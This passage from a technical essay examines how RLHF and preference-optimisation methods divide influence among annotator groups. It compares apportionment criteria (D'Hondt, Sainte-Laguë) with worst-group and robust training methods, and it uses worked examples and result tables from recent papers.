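One of their examples shows that this ties influence only loosely to weight. Thirty per cent of people rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3. Another 45 per cent rank them 2, 1, 3, and the remaining 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. The Borda scores are 1.3, 1.2 and 0.5, so the policy always gives response 1, and the largest group never gets its favourite, response 2. If that group falsely ranks response 1 last, its weight is still 45 per cent, but the scores become 0.85, 1.2 and 0.95, and the policy always gives response 2.

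The result of honest voting is a reasonable compromise, since a majority prefers response 1 to each of the others. But an election with a single winner can't give proportional representation.

The winner also depends on which responses the developer asks people to compare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups that have different favourites. Raising a third response's share of the alternatives from 2 to 4 per cent changes the winner from one group's favourite to the other's. Nobody's opinion or weight has changed, and collecting more data of the same kind would not reverse the result.

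Borda count can favour responses that few people like much. Shirali and colleagues applied it to a Pew survey of 5,101 people about how likely they were to consider an electric car. The method ranked "not too likely" first, although that answer was only the second or third preference of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else.

The Borda result assumes that the data show what fraction of people prefer each response. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe that usually only one person labels each comparison. Where several people do, they propose recording only the majority's choice, which makes the fit rank responses by the number of rivals they beat. This achieves their aim of ensuring that a response which beats every rival comes first, but it makes influence less proportional. In the 60/40 case, the data would show unanimous support for response 1, and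 no choice of $\beta$ could recover the minority's share.

### Confident and uncertain people

Two people with the same weight may not affect the fit equally. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, study what happens when a developer fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons. They assume that scores are linear in the features of a response and that the differences between responses are normally distributed. The result then points in the direction of a weighted average of people's preferences, and each person's weight in that average is proportional to the mean of

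$$q(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the person picks the first of two responses. This quantity is 0.25 for someone who could go either way and about 0.01 for someone who is 99 per cent sure. The fit therefore gives more weight to uncertain people than to confident ones, on top of any weights the developer sets.

Under the assumptions of Aouad and colleagues, as a person's preferences grow very strong, their weight falls at the same rate, so their total effect on the fit levels off instead of disappearing. The paper's inference that the fit ignores people with the strongest preferences therefore does not follow. Someone whose preferences are four times as strong as a moderate person's gets less than half the weight and has not quite twice the effect.

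Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Aouad and colleagues want to recover the average strength of preference, and a pooled fit can get this badly wrong. In their example, 70 per cent of people slightly prefer one option and 30 per cent strongly prefer the other. The fit picks the majority's option no matter how strongly the minority feels. A developer who wants every person to have an equal say might welcome a limit on how much strong feelings count.

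Their alternative, the sign estimator, uses a loss that counts only whether the model ranks each pair as the annotator did. If people's views are spread symmetrically around the average, this recovers the ranking by average preference. In simulations with AI stand-ins for real users, it reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63 to 41 degrees, and disagreement with the population's overall preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. But the method still follows the majority choice on each pair, so it would choose the same option in the 70/30 example, and influence would still not be proportional.

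### A policy designed to be proportional

Kim and colleagues apply proportionality to the policy itself. If $w_k$ is the share of the population whose favourite response is $y_k$, their axiom of population-proportional alignment requires that

$$\frac{\pi(y_k)}{w_k} \ge \alpha \quad \text{for every group } k,$$

where $\alpha$ is greater than 0 and may depend on the population's rankings. At $\alpha = 1$ the policy is exactly proportional. The left-hand side is a representation ratio, with a share of the answers in place of a share of the weight.

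The D'Hondt criterion caps the largest ratio, while this axiom sets a minimum for the smallest, as Adams's criterion does. Each limit constrains the opposite extreme only loosely. If no ratio is below 0.5, a group with 60 per cent of the people can't have a ratio above 1.33, but a group with 10 per cent could have one as high as 5.5. If no ratio is above 1.33, the group with 60 per cent has a ratio of at least 0.78, but any group with less than a quarter of the people could get nothing. The axiom prevents a group's favourite from disappearing, and D'Hondt's criterion prevents one group from taking much more than its share. Standard training without a penalty fails the axiom for every $\alpha$, as the near-tie shows.

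A second axiom limits what a group can gain by misreporting its rankings. After any such manipulation, the probability of the group's favourite must not exceed $\gamma_1 w_k + \gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1 > 0$ and $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1$. Only a group that makes up the whole population could be certain of its favourite. The method of Kim and colleagues satisfies this axiom with both constants equal to one half, so a group with 40 per cent of the people cannot raise its favourite's probability above 70 per cent by misreporting. The guarantee is loose for small groups, since the limit for a group with 10 per cent is 55 per cent.

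The method needs no group labels. For each response $y_k$, it finds $u_k$, the smallest share of people who prefer $y_k$ in any pairing with a rival. Everyone whose favourite is $y_k$ prefers it in every pairing, so $w_k$ can't exceed $u_k$. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to $u_k$, so every group's ratio is at least $1/\sum_j u_j$.

With two responses this gives exact proportionality. With three or more, comparisons may not reveal the groups' sizes. Kim and colleagues describe two populations in which two-thirds of people prefer response 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3. In one population, each response is the favourite of a third of the people. In the other, two-thirds favour response 1 and one-third favour response 3. Both populations produce the same comparisons, so any method that uses only comparisons must give them the same policy. Here $u$ is 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3 for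 responses 1, 2 and 3, and the policy gives them 50, 25 and 25 per cent of the time. No group's ratio falls below 0.75 in either population, but in the second a quarter of the answers are response 2, which is nobody's favourite.

The problem grows with the number of responses. With $M$ responses, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee a smallest ratio above $2/M$ for every population. For 20 responses, that limit is 0.1. A developer who recorded each annotator's favourite response would not have this problem.

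Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, and on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One language task was to name a favourite colour, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated people. The other two used prompts from a set of 52,000 and two simulated groups, with 80 and 20 per cent of the population. The groups differed either in expertise or in whether they liked a friendly style. The win rate is the chance that a random person prefers the policy's answer to a comparison answer, which was a random film in the film task and the untrained model's answer in the language tasks.

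| Task | Training | Win rate | Smallest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Standard, no penalty | 0.78 | 0 |
| Films | Proportional | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Colours | DPO | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Colours | Proportional | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Expertise | DPO | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Expertise | Proportional | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Style | DPO | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Style | Proportional | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Some loss of win rate is unavoidable, because a policy that sometimes gives the minority's favourite will please fewer people on average. A setting in the method lets the developer trade win rate against proportionality. In the film task, one nearly proportional setting also reduced the average gain from misreporting from 0.061 to less than 0.001.

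The results for language models are less convincing. The last two tasks have only two kinds of answer, so in theory the proportional method should reach a smallest ratio of 1, but it reached 0.14 and 0.50. If the group that lost out was the minority, its kind of answer appeared about 3 per cent of the time in one task and 10 per cent in the other, instead of 20. Kim and colleagues say that using GPT-4.1 to classify the answers introduced noise, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the training.

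### Sharing out decisions across prompts

A group can also have proportional influence if it wins on some prompts and loses on others. In the emoji example from Peters, tracking raters from prompt to prompt lets the 40 per cent who like emojis win on about 40 per cent of prompts.

Phragmén's rule does this by treating each decision like a seat on a jury and keeping the largest load on any rater as small as possible. Suppose 60 of 100 raters dislike emojis and 40 enjoy them. A decision against emojis adds 1/60 to the load of each person who dislikes them, and a decision in favour adds 1/40 to the load of each person who enjoys them. The majority wins the first decision, and the minority wins the second because 1/40 is less than 2/60. After five prompts the majority has won three and the minority two. These loads are the reciprocals of D'Hondt's quotients, with prompts in place of seats. Sainte-Laguë's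 divisors would also give three and two, and over thousands of prompts the two methods would hardly differ.

Real groups seldom disagree about everything, so the guarantee depends on how often a group's members agree with each other. AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024) explains that if 30 per cent of voters all approve the same option in half of the rounds, at least 15 per cent of all decisions, rounded down, must each be approved by at least one member of that group. Phragmén's rule meets this standard without using information about later rounds.

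The same article also directly compares equal weights with equal influence in the experiment on self-driving cars mentioned earlier, with each country counted as one voter. One model learned from a pool with the same number of judgements from every country, so all the countries had equal allocated shares. Its decisions were still much like those of a majority vote in each round. Combining separate models for each country by proportional rules spread satisfaction more equally and lowered average satisfaction only slightly.

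Proportional decisions can still lose their effect when they are used as training data. Peters warns that proportionality might go "missing" while the preference model is being fitted or during reinforcement learning, as the 60/40 calculation shows. Suppose the aggregated data favour emojis on 40 per cent of prompts, but nothing about the prompts indicates which ones. The fitted gap is again $\ln 1.5$, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy uses emojis in about 2 per cent of its answers. The minority keeps its share only if its prompts have something recognisable in common, such as casual conversation, or if the system applies the rule each time it answers.

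In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) ask whether a single fixed scoring rule can be proportional over many decisions. They represent each type of person by a direction in a space of features, and an item scores higher the further it lies in that direction. A rule is proportional if it agrees with each type on a share of item pairs at least as large as that type's share of the population. The usual method, averaging the directions, can fail completely. If 60 per cent of people have one direction and 40 per cent have the opposite one, the average points in the majority's direction and the rule never agrees with the minority.

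They propose the angular mean, the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's directions. If items are spread evenly in all directions, two rules with a given angle between them agree on a fraction $1 - \text{angle}/180°$ of pairs. In the example, the angular mean lies 72 degrees from the majority's direction and 108 from the minority's, so it agrees with the majority on exactly 60 per cent of pairs and with the minority on exactly 40 per cent. Baharav and colleagues prove that when items are spread this way, every type gets at least its share.

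The direction in this example, 72 degrees from the majority's, also has a drawback, because it gives about three times as much weight to features that neither side cares about as to the one they dispute. The minority gets its 40 per cent because these irrelevant features settle many of the disagreements.

Simple averaging did about as well as the angular mean on real preferences about self-driving cars, kidney transplants and food donations, because people's preferences were similar. The choice of method mattered when Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features on which people differed most. In the kidney data, averaging then left at least one person with only 0.3 times the agreement they were entitled to, while the angular mean gave everyone at least 3.3 times. But each of the 404 people was entitled to agreement on only 0.25 per cent of pairs, so even 3.3 times that is less than 1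 per cent.

### Questions with a right answer

Proportional influence is a poor goal when people disagree about facts. If 60 per cent of annotators recognise the correct dose of a medicine and 40 per cent don't, a proportional policy gives the wrong dose 40 per cent of the time. Magnifying the majority's influence silences a minority on emojis, but it is useful here, because a majority vote of 101 people, each independently right 60 per cent of the time, is right about 98 per cent of the time.

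Peters raises this problem too. Annotators' preferences mix judgements of objective quality with personal taste, and he suggests that majority rules might be better at avoiding false statements. Shirali and colleagues likewise say that one policy for everyone may be preferable when truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an approach in which differences between people are "not noise to be averaged away". That description fits differences in taste, such as whether people like emojis, but not disagreements about facts, such as the correct dose.

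The objection limits where proportionality should apply but doesn't defeat the idea. A developer could settle correctness by majority or expert judgement and reserve proportionality for tone, style and contested values. Most answers involve both, so annotators would have to judge correctness separately from everything else.

Someone also has to decide which questions are factual, and that decision can exclude a group's view completely. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about safety rules, and asks researchers to report who defines each constraint and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. It would make sense for developers to report the same about questions they treat as settled.

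Even on factual questions, a majority isn't always the best judge, because its members' errors may not be independent and a small group may know things that the majority doesn't. A varied panel is therefore useful, but the weights should reflect how reliable people are on the subject, which neither D'Hondt nor Sainte-Laguë measures.

### Applying the criteria to answers instead of weights

If influence should be proportional, the criteria have to apply to the policy's answers on prompts where groups disagree for legitimate reasons. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) defines proportionality similarly, by summing the squared differences between each group's share of the benefit and the share it is due. That sum is Hamilton's criterion applied to outcomes. Dividing each squared difference by the group's due share would give Sainte-Laguë's criterion.

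To calculate such an index, let a group's outcome share, $o_i$, be the average probability that the policy gives to the group's preferred response. When several groups prefer the same response, they divide that probability in proportion to their target shares, $v_i$. If every response is some group's favourite, the outcome shares add up to 1. The D'Hondt criterion minimises the largest $o_i/v_i$, and the Sainte-Laguë criterion minimises $\sum_i (o_i - v_i)^2/v_i$.

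In the example with targets of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, suppose that each group stands alone on a third of the prompts. With weights exactly on target and $\beta = 0.5$, the outcome shares are 56, 27 and 17 per cent. The largest ratio of outcome share to target is 1.13 and the Sainte-Laguë index is 0.017, although the weights themselves are perfect by both criteria. Group C gets 83 per cent of its target share overall, but only 29 per cent on the prompts where it stands alone, so a developer should report results on those prompts separately.

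As with weights, the target shares are the best result under both criteria if the policy can reach them. The policy may not be able to reach them when the same weights and the same value of $\beta$ are used for every prompt, and the best compromise can then differ between the two criteria.

An outcome share is still only a proxy for influence, because a group can get its preferred answers by luck. If the starting model gives response 2 nine times the probability of response 1, the 40 per cent who prefer response 2 get it 86 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$. To separate influence from luck, the developer would have to retrain with a different weight for that group and see how much the answers change. Measuring outcome shares takes much less work. Once the developer knows which response each group prefers, about 1,000 independently sampled answers are enough to estimate a 12 per cent share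 to within 2 percentage points.

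## Limiting over-representation is not protecting the worst-served group

D'Hondt's criterion is a minimax rule, because it makes the largest representation ratio as small as possible. Researchers who train models use the same word for a different aim, which is to make the largest loss of any group as small as possible:

$$\text{D'Hondt: } \min_{s}\,\max_i \frac{s_i}{v_i} \qquad\qquad \text{worst-group training: } \min_{\theta}\,\max_i L_i(\theta).$$

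Limiting over-representation restrains whichever group has the most weight relative to its size. Protecting the worst-served group doesn't take size into account, so it can give a small group most of the weight, which is a very bad result by D'Hondt's criterion.

### Equal shares with unequal service

A group can have exactly the share it is due and still be poorly served. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, August 2026) reports a simulation in which 60 artificial raters made 971 comparisons. The raters were in three groups of 20, who wanted short, detailed and technical answers respectively. A single reward model fitted to all the data agreed with 56.2 per cent of the best-served group's choices and 40.3 per cent of the worst-served group's, a gap of 15.9 percentage points. Dividing the data into three clusters and fitting a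 separate model to each reduced the gap to 9.6 points and raised overall accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 per cent.

All three groups in Gopinadh and colleagues' simulation had 20 members and supplied similar numbers of comparisons. With equal targets, every representation ratio was about 1, so both D'Hondt's and Sainte-Laguë's criteria would have required little correction. The researchers label the best-served group the majority and blame the gap on majorities outweighing minorities, but the simulation is better evidence that one model can't satisfy people who want opposite things.

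The study is also small. Its test set was a quarter of the raters, or roughly 80 comparisons per group, so each group's accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The narrower gap could be due to chance. The gain in overall accuracy is too large to be due to chance, but the single model used for comparison did worse than random guessing. The study trained only reward models, not a policy.

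### Weights that follow the losses

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to equalise service. It finds the groups by alternately assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and refitting each reward model to the people assigned to it. At each step, the policy then trains on the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest average reward, and every other group has a weight of zero.

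In a test with the small model GPT-2, 80 per cent of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were positive and short. This is an easy case because the two preferences are compatible, as a review can be both positive and short.

A larger test used GPT-4 to play annotators from two groups. As the ratio between the groups went from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70 to 42 per cent. The new method also beat a policy trained on an equal mix, for both groups in each of three pairs. Equal mixing already gives the groups the same share, so separate reward models probably account for part of the gain. The evidence is thin, though, because GPT-4 judged answers to only 50 prompts.

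Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, brought the idea to direct preference optimisation. They write the problem as a game:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\alpha}\,\sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\theta).$$

One player picks the group weights $\alpha$, which are non-negative and add up to 1, to make the loss large, while the other adjusts the model to make it small. After each comparison, the algorithm multiplies the weight of the group that supplied it by a factor that grows with the loss, then rescales all the weights.

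Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant of this on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B. The weights rose for the two countries that the model initially handled worst. The worst country's final loss was lower than in training without group weights, and the gap between the best and worst countries narrowed. But the prompts named the country, so the model could give different answers for Egypt and Japan and seldom had to choose between them.

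When a model does have to choose, the weights can end up far from the targets. Suppose group A, with 88 per cent of the population, always prefers response 1, while group C, with 12 per cent, splits 60 to 40 in favour of response 2. Let $p$ be the reward model's probability that a person prefers response 1. A's loss is $-\ln p$, and C's is $-0.4\ln p - 0.6\ln(1-p)$. The larger of the two losses is smallest at $p = 0.5$, where both are 0.69. Minimising the weighted loss gives $p = 0.5$ when A's weight is one-sixth and C's is five-sixths.

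Group C then has 83 per cent of the weight, a representation ratio of 6.9. Its weight would be the same if it made up 1 per cent of the population. The fitted model scores the two responses equally, although 93 per cent of people prefer the first.

### Adaptive weights for every group

A method from April 2026 aims for a middle course between averaging the groups and using only the worst one. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, let each group keep its data private. The policy's answers go out to all the groups. For each group, a small model predicts how its members would have answered, and the group returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well the policy's answer matches. The server keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's scores, with 80 per cent from the past and 20 per cent from the latest round, and calculates the weights as

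$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}.$$

A group that scores 0.1 below another gets 2.7 times its weight, and no weight is ever zero.

The method returns to plain averaging when the groups' scores are nearly equal, specifically when $1/(1+c^2)$, averaged over questions, is at least 0.99. Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, and $c^2$ is the Sainte-Laguë index with scores in place of seats and the same target for every group. One training method therefore already uses a version of Sainte-Laguë's measure to switch group weights on and off, though this version measures how well groups are served and counts each group once, whatever its size.

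Srewa and colleagues compared their method with averaging and with a rule that uses only the lowest score. They used three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters and two surveys, one grouped by country and the other by US demographic group. In the task shown below, the model gave a single ranking of the possible answers to each question. It was scored for each group on how well that ranking matched the group's own predicted ranking, with 1 being a perfect score.

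| Groups and model | Worst group: averaging | Worst group: lowest score only | Worst group: adaptive | All groups: averaging | All groups: lowest score only | All groups: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 | 0.469 | 0.475 | 0.511 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.451 | 0.536 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 | 0.416 | 0.422 | 0.442 |
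| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 | 0.518 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.475 | 0.434 | 0.499 |
| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.424 | 0.428 | 0.450 |

The worst group's largest gain over averaging is 28 per cent, in the first row. Part of this gain is due to how badly averaging did there, since the same model scored 0.434 for its worst group before any of this training. In a second task, the model gave a single estimate of what percentage of people would pick each answer, and its score for each group depended on how close this was to the group's own predicted percentages. Most of the worst group's gains in that task were between 2 and 4 per cent.

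With countries as groups, the adaptive weights did better than the lowest-score rule even for the worst group. No other rule could do better on that measure than one that fully maximised the worst group's average score, at least on the training data. The lowest-score rule therefore probably fell short because of how it trains, perhaps because its training signal keeps switching from one group to another. With US groups, the lowest-score rule did better than the adaptive weights for the worst group in two of the three models.

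All the methods in this comparison treat groups as equals regardless of size, so the experiment can't show what giving each person an equal say would have achieved. The scores also compare the policy with predicted survey answers instead of real ones, and those predictions come from the same predictor that supplied the training signal.

### Limiting how far the weights can move

Worst-group training is a case of distributionally robust optimisation. According to *DARC* (2026), this means minimising the worst average loss over a set of possible populations around the one in the data. For groups, the problem becomes

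$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{s \in U}\,\sum_i s_i L_i(\theta),$$

where $U$ is the set of permitted weights. If $U$ contains only the target shares, this is ordinary weighted training. If it contains every possible set of weights, it is worst-group training. The two apportionment criteria offer limits between these extremes, because a developer can admit only weights whose largest ratio, or whose Sainte-Laguë index, stays below a chosen value.

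If three groups have target shares of 60, 28 and 12 per cent and current losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the average loss weighted by target share is 0.34. The table shows the permitted weights that make the average loss largest.

| Limit | A | B | C | Largest ratio | Sainte-Laguë index | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target shares only | 0.600 | 0.280 | 0.120 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.340 |
| No ratio above 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.150 | 1.25 | 0.0417 | 0.375 |
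| Index at most 0.0417 | 0.524 | 0.295 | 0.181 | 1.51 | 0.0417 | 0.386 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8.33 | 7.33 | 0.900 |

The D'Hondt limit raises the groups in order of loss, highest first. C gets 1.25 times its target, then B does, and A is left with half of the weight. B's ratio rises as much as C's, although B's loss is only slightly above average. The Sainte-Laguë limit gives B a ratio of 1.05 and C one of 1.51, so most of the extra weight goes to C, the group with the highest loss. But a developer who uses it can't promise that no group will get more than 1.25 times its target.

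The cap on ratios also has a meaning in terms of people. If nobody may have more than 1.25 times an equal say, all the weight can fit on 80 per cent of the population, because $1/1.25 = 0.8$. The loss of 0.375 is therefore the average loss of the worst-served 80 per cent, who are everyone in B and C and two-thirds of A. This kind of average is known as conditional value at risk. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) gives the usual formula, which for a cap of $t$ becomes

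$$\min_{\eta}\;\Big\{\eta + t\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-\eta)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss of a randomly chosen person, and $(L-\eta)^+$ is the amount by which it exceeds $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. With $t = 1.25$, the minimum is again 0.375, at $\eta = 0.2$. Raising the cap to 2 would protect the worst-served half. At a cap of 2.5, B and C can take all the weight, leaving none for A, which has 60 per cent of the people.

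The Sainte-Laguë limit works like a penalty on unequal losses. Let $\bar L$ be the average loss at the target shares, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of losses across people, and $\rho$ the limit on the index. Moving the weights away from the targets raises the loss by

$$\sum_i v_i\,(r_i - 1)(L_i - \bar L) \;\le\; \sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma,$$

where $r_i = s_i/v_i$. This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the two sides are equal when each group's $r_i - 1$ is proportional to how far its loss is above or below average. The worst case is therefore $\bar L + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma$, or $0.34 + 0.204 \times 0.224 = 0.386$.

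A penalty on spread is too strong if making the best-served group worse off would improve the total. In this example, that happens once the limit on the index exceeds 2.57, where the formula would give A a negative weight. The robust version avoids this because it does not let weights fall below zero.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their original objective may be too conservative, and suggest fixing part of each group's weight and letting the rest follow the losses:

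$$(1-\chi)\,\mu_g + \chi\,\alpha_g.$$

If the fixed weights $\mu_g$ are the target shares, no group's ratio can fall below $1-\chi$. This is a floor, as in Adams's method, and it only loosely limits how far a small group can exceed its target share. With $\chi = 0.25$, a group with 1 per cent of the target could rise to almost 26 times its target share.

All these weights depend on the current losses, so a developer would recalculate them during training. Nobody seems to have tested either apportionment limit on annotator groups with target shares.

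### Equal say or equal service

The argument for equal say is that it treats people alike regardless of how satisfied they are. A developer can check the shares before training, and nobody gets more weight for being hard to please. Its weakness is that people experience the model's answers rather than their group's weight in training. In the previous section's example, a group with its proportional 20 per cent of the weight got its preferred answer only 6 per cent of the time on prompts where no other group shared its preference.

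The argument for equal service starts from those answers. It is strongest when the model serves a group badly because it lacks knowledge, for instance because it was trained on little text in that group's language. Extra weight can then help the group without making the model much worse for others. When groups want opposite answers, serving one group better means serving another worse, and serving a small group equally well requires giving each of its members far more weight than each member of a larger group.

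Giving equal service enough priority can make the target shares irrelevant. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a limited budget of human labels among people when AI-generated labels cover the rest. Its objective has fixed weights for people the developer considers important, and a separate setting for how much to prioritize people whose preferences the labels represent badly. The paper proves that when this priority is strong enough, the best allocation is the same whatever the fixed weights are, provided that only one allocation is best for the worst-off person.

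In Ding and colleagues' experiments on simulated people, even fixed weights could have large effects. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people gave that tenth more than a third of the human labels. The accuracy of its labels rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while accuracy fell on average and for the worst-served tenth. Adding a strong priority for badly represented people recovered 1.2 to 1.5 points for the worst-served tenth. The effects were much smaller after training. When the researchers trained policies on two of the datasets under four combinations of these settings, the results for people seen in training differed by at most 0.13 points on any measure.

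Equal weights for groups are sometimes more accurate. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, had language models estimate how people in 131 countries answered survey questions by combining estimates for demographic groups within each country. Averaged over four models, the distance from the real answers was 0.274 with equal weights and 0.280 with population weights, even though population weights should be ideal for this task. Wu and colleagues found larger errors in larger groups, which helps to explain the result. Their population weights were also approximate, because they treated traits such as age and religion as independent. The difference is small, and it isn't evidence of how much say a group deserves.

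### Which groups, and which losses

Worst-group rules depend heavily on how the developer draws the groups. If the developer merges B and C, which have losses of 0.4 and 0.9, the combined group has a loss of 0.55. It is still the worst-served group, but 70 per cent of its weight goes to B's members, whereas C had all the weight before the merger. Under fractional target weights, regrouping leaves each category's total unchanged.

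If every annotator were a separate group, careless ones could easily be the worst served. No scores can predict random clicks, so an annotator who clicks at random has an expected loss of at least 0.69 whatever the model does. Training to protect the worst-served group would then push the model towards indifference between responses to accommodate people who hadn't read them. A cap on ratios would limit the damage, because each careless annotator could have at most 1.25 times an equal say.

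Broad groups create the opposite problem. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point to earlier fairness research in which guarantees for broad demographic groups hid large errors in smaller ones. According to *TPO* (2026), worst-group methods also treat each group's data as fixed, so they don't protect against changes within a group.

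Losses are also hard to compare between groups. Chakraborty and colleagues' method finds the group with the lowest reward, but Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful only relative to one another, so adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model could stop that group from ever counting as the worst off. Comparing losses avoids this problem because losses depend only on differences between scores. But the size of those differences reflects how strongly people prefer one response to another, and *MixDPO* (2026) points out that alignment datasets don't record preference strength directly.

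A group's loss may also be high only because its members disagree. In the example with the 60–40 split, no model could bring C's loss below 0.67. At $p = 0.5$, C's loss was only 0.02 above that minimum, while A's was 0.69 above its minimum of zero. Brodkey and colleagues observe that worst-group training controls the largest loss, not how far each group's loss is above its minimum. Equalising these excess losses would move $p$ to 0.75, much closer to what most people want.

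Brodkey and colleagues compare each group's satisfaction with what the best fixed mix of responses for that group would give. Their method chooses a person's response based on the groups that person belongs to, which can overlap. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. For each group, they divided the satisfaction its best fixed mix would give by the satisfaction it actually got, so a lower ratio is better. The worst group's ratio averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with a method that chose one mix for everybody. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so the worst-served group would have been better off with a random coffee than with the mix chosen for the whole population.

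The method avoids much of the conflict by giving different people different answers. It can't do that for decisions that have to be the same for everyone, such as which requests a model refuses.
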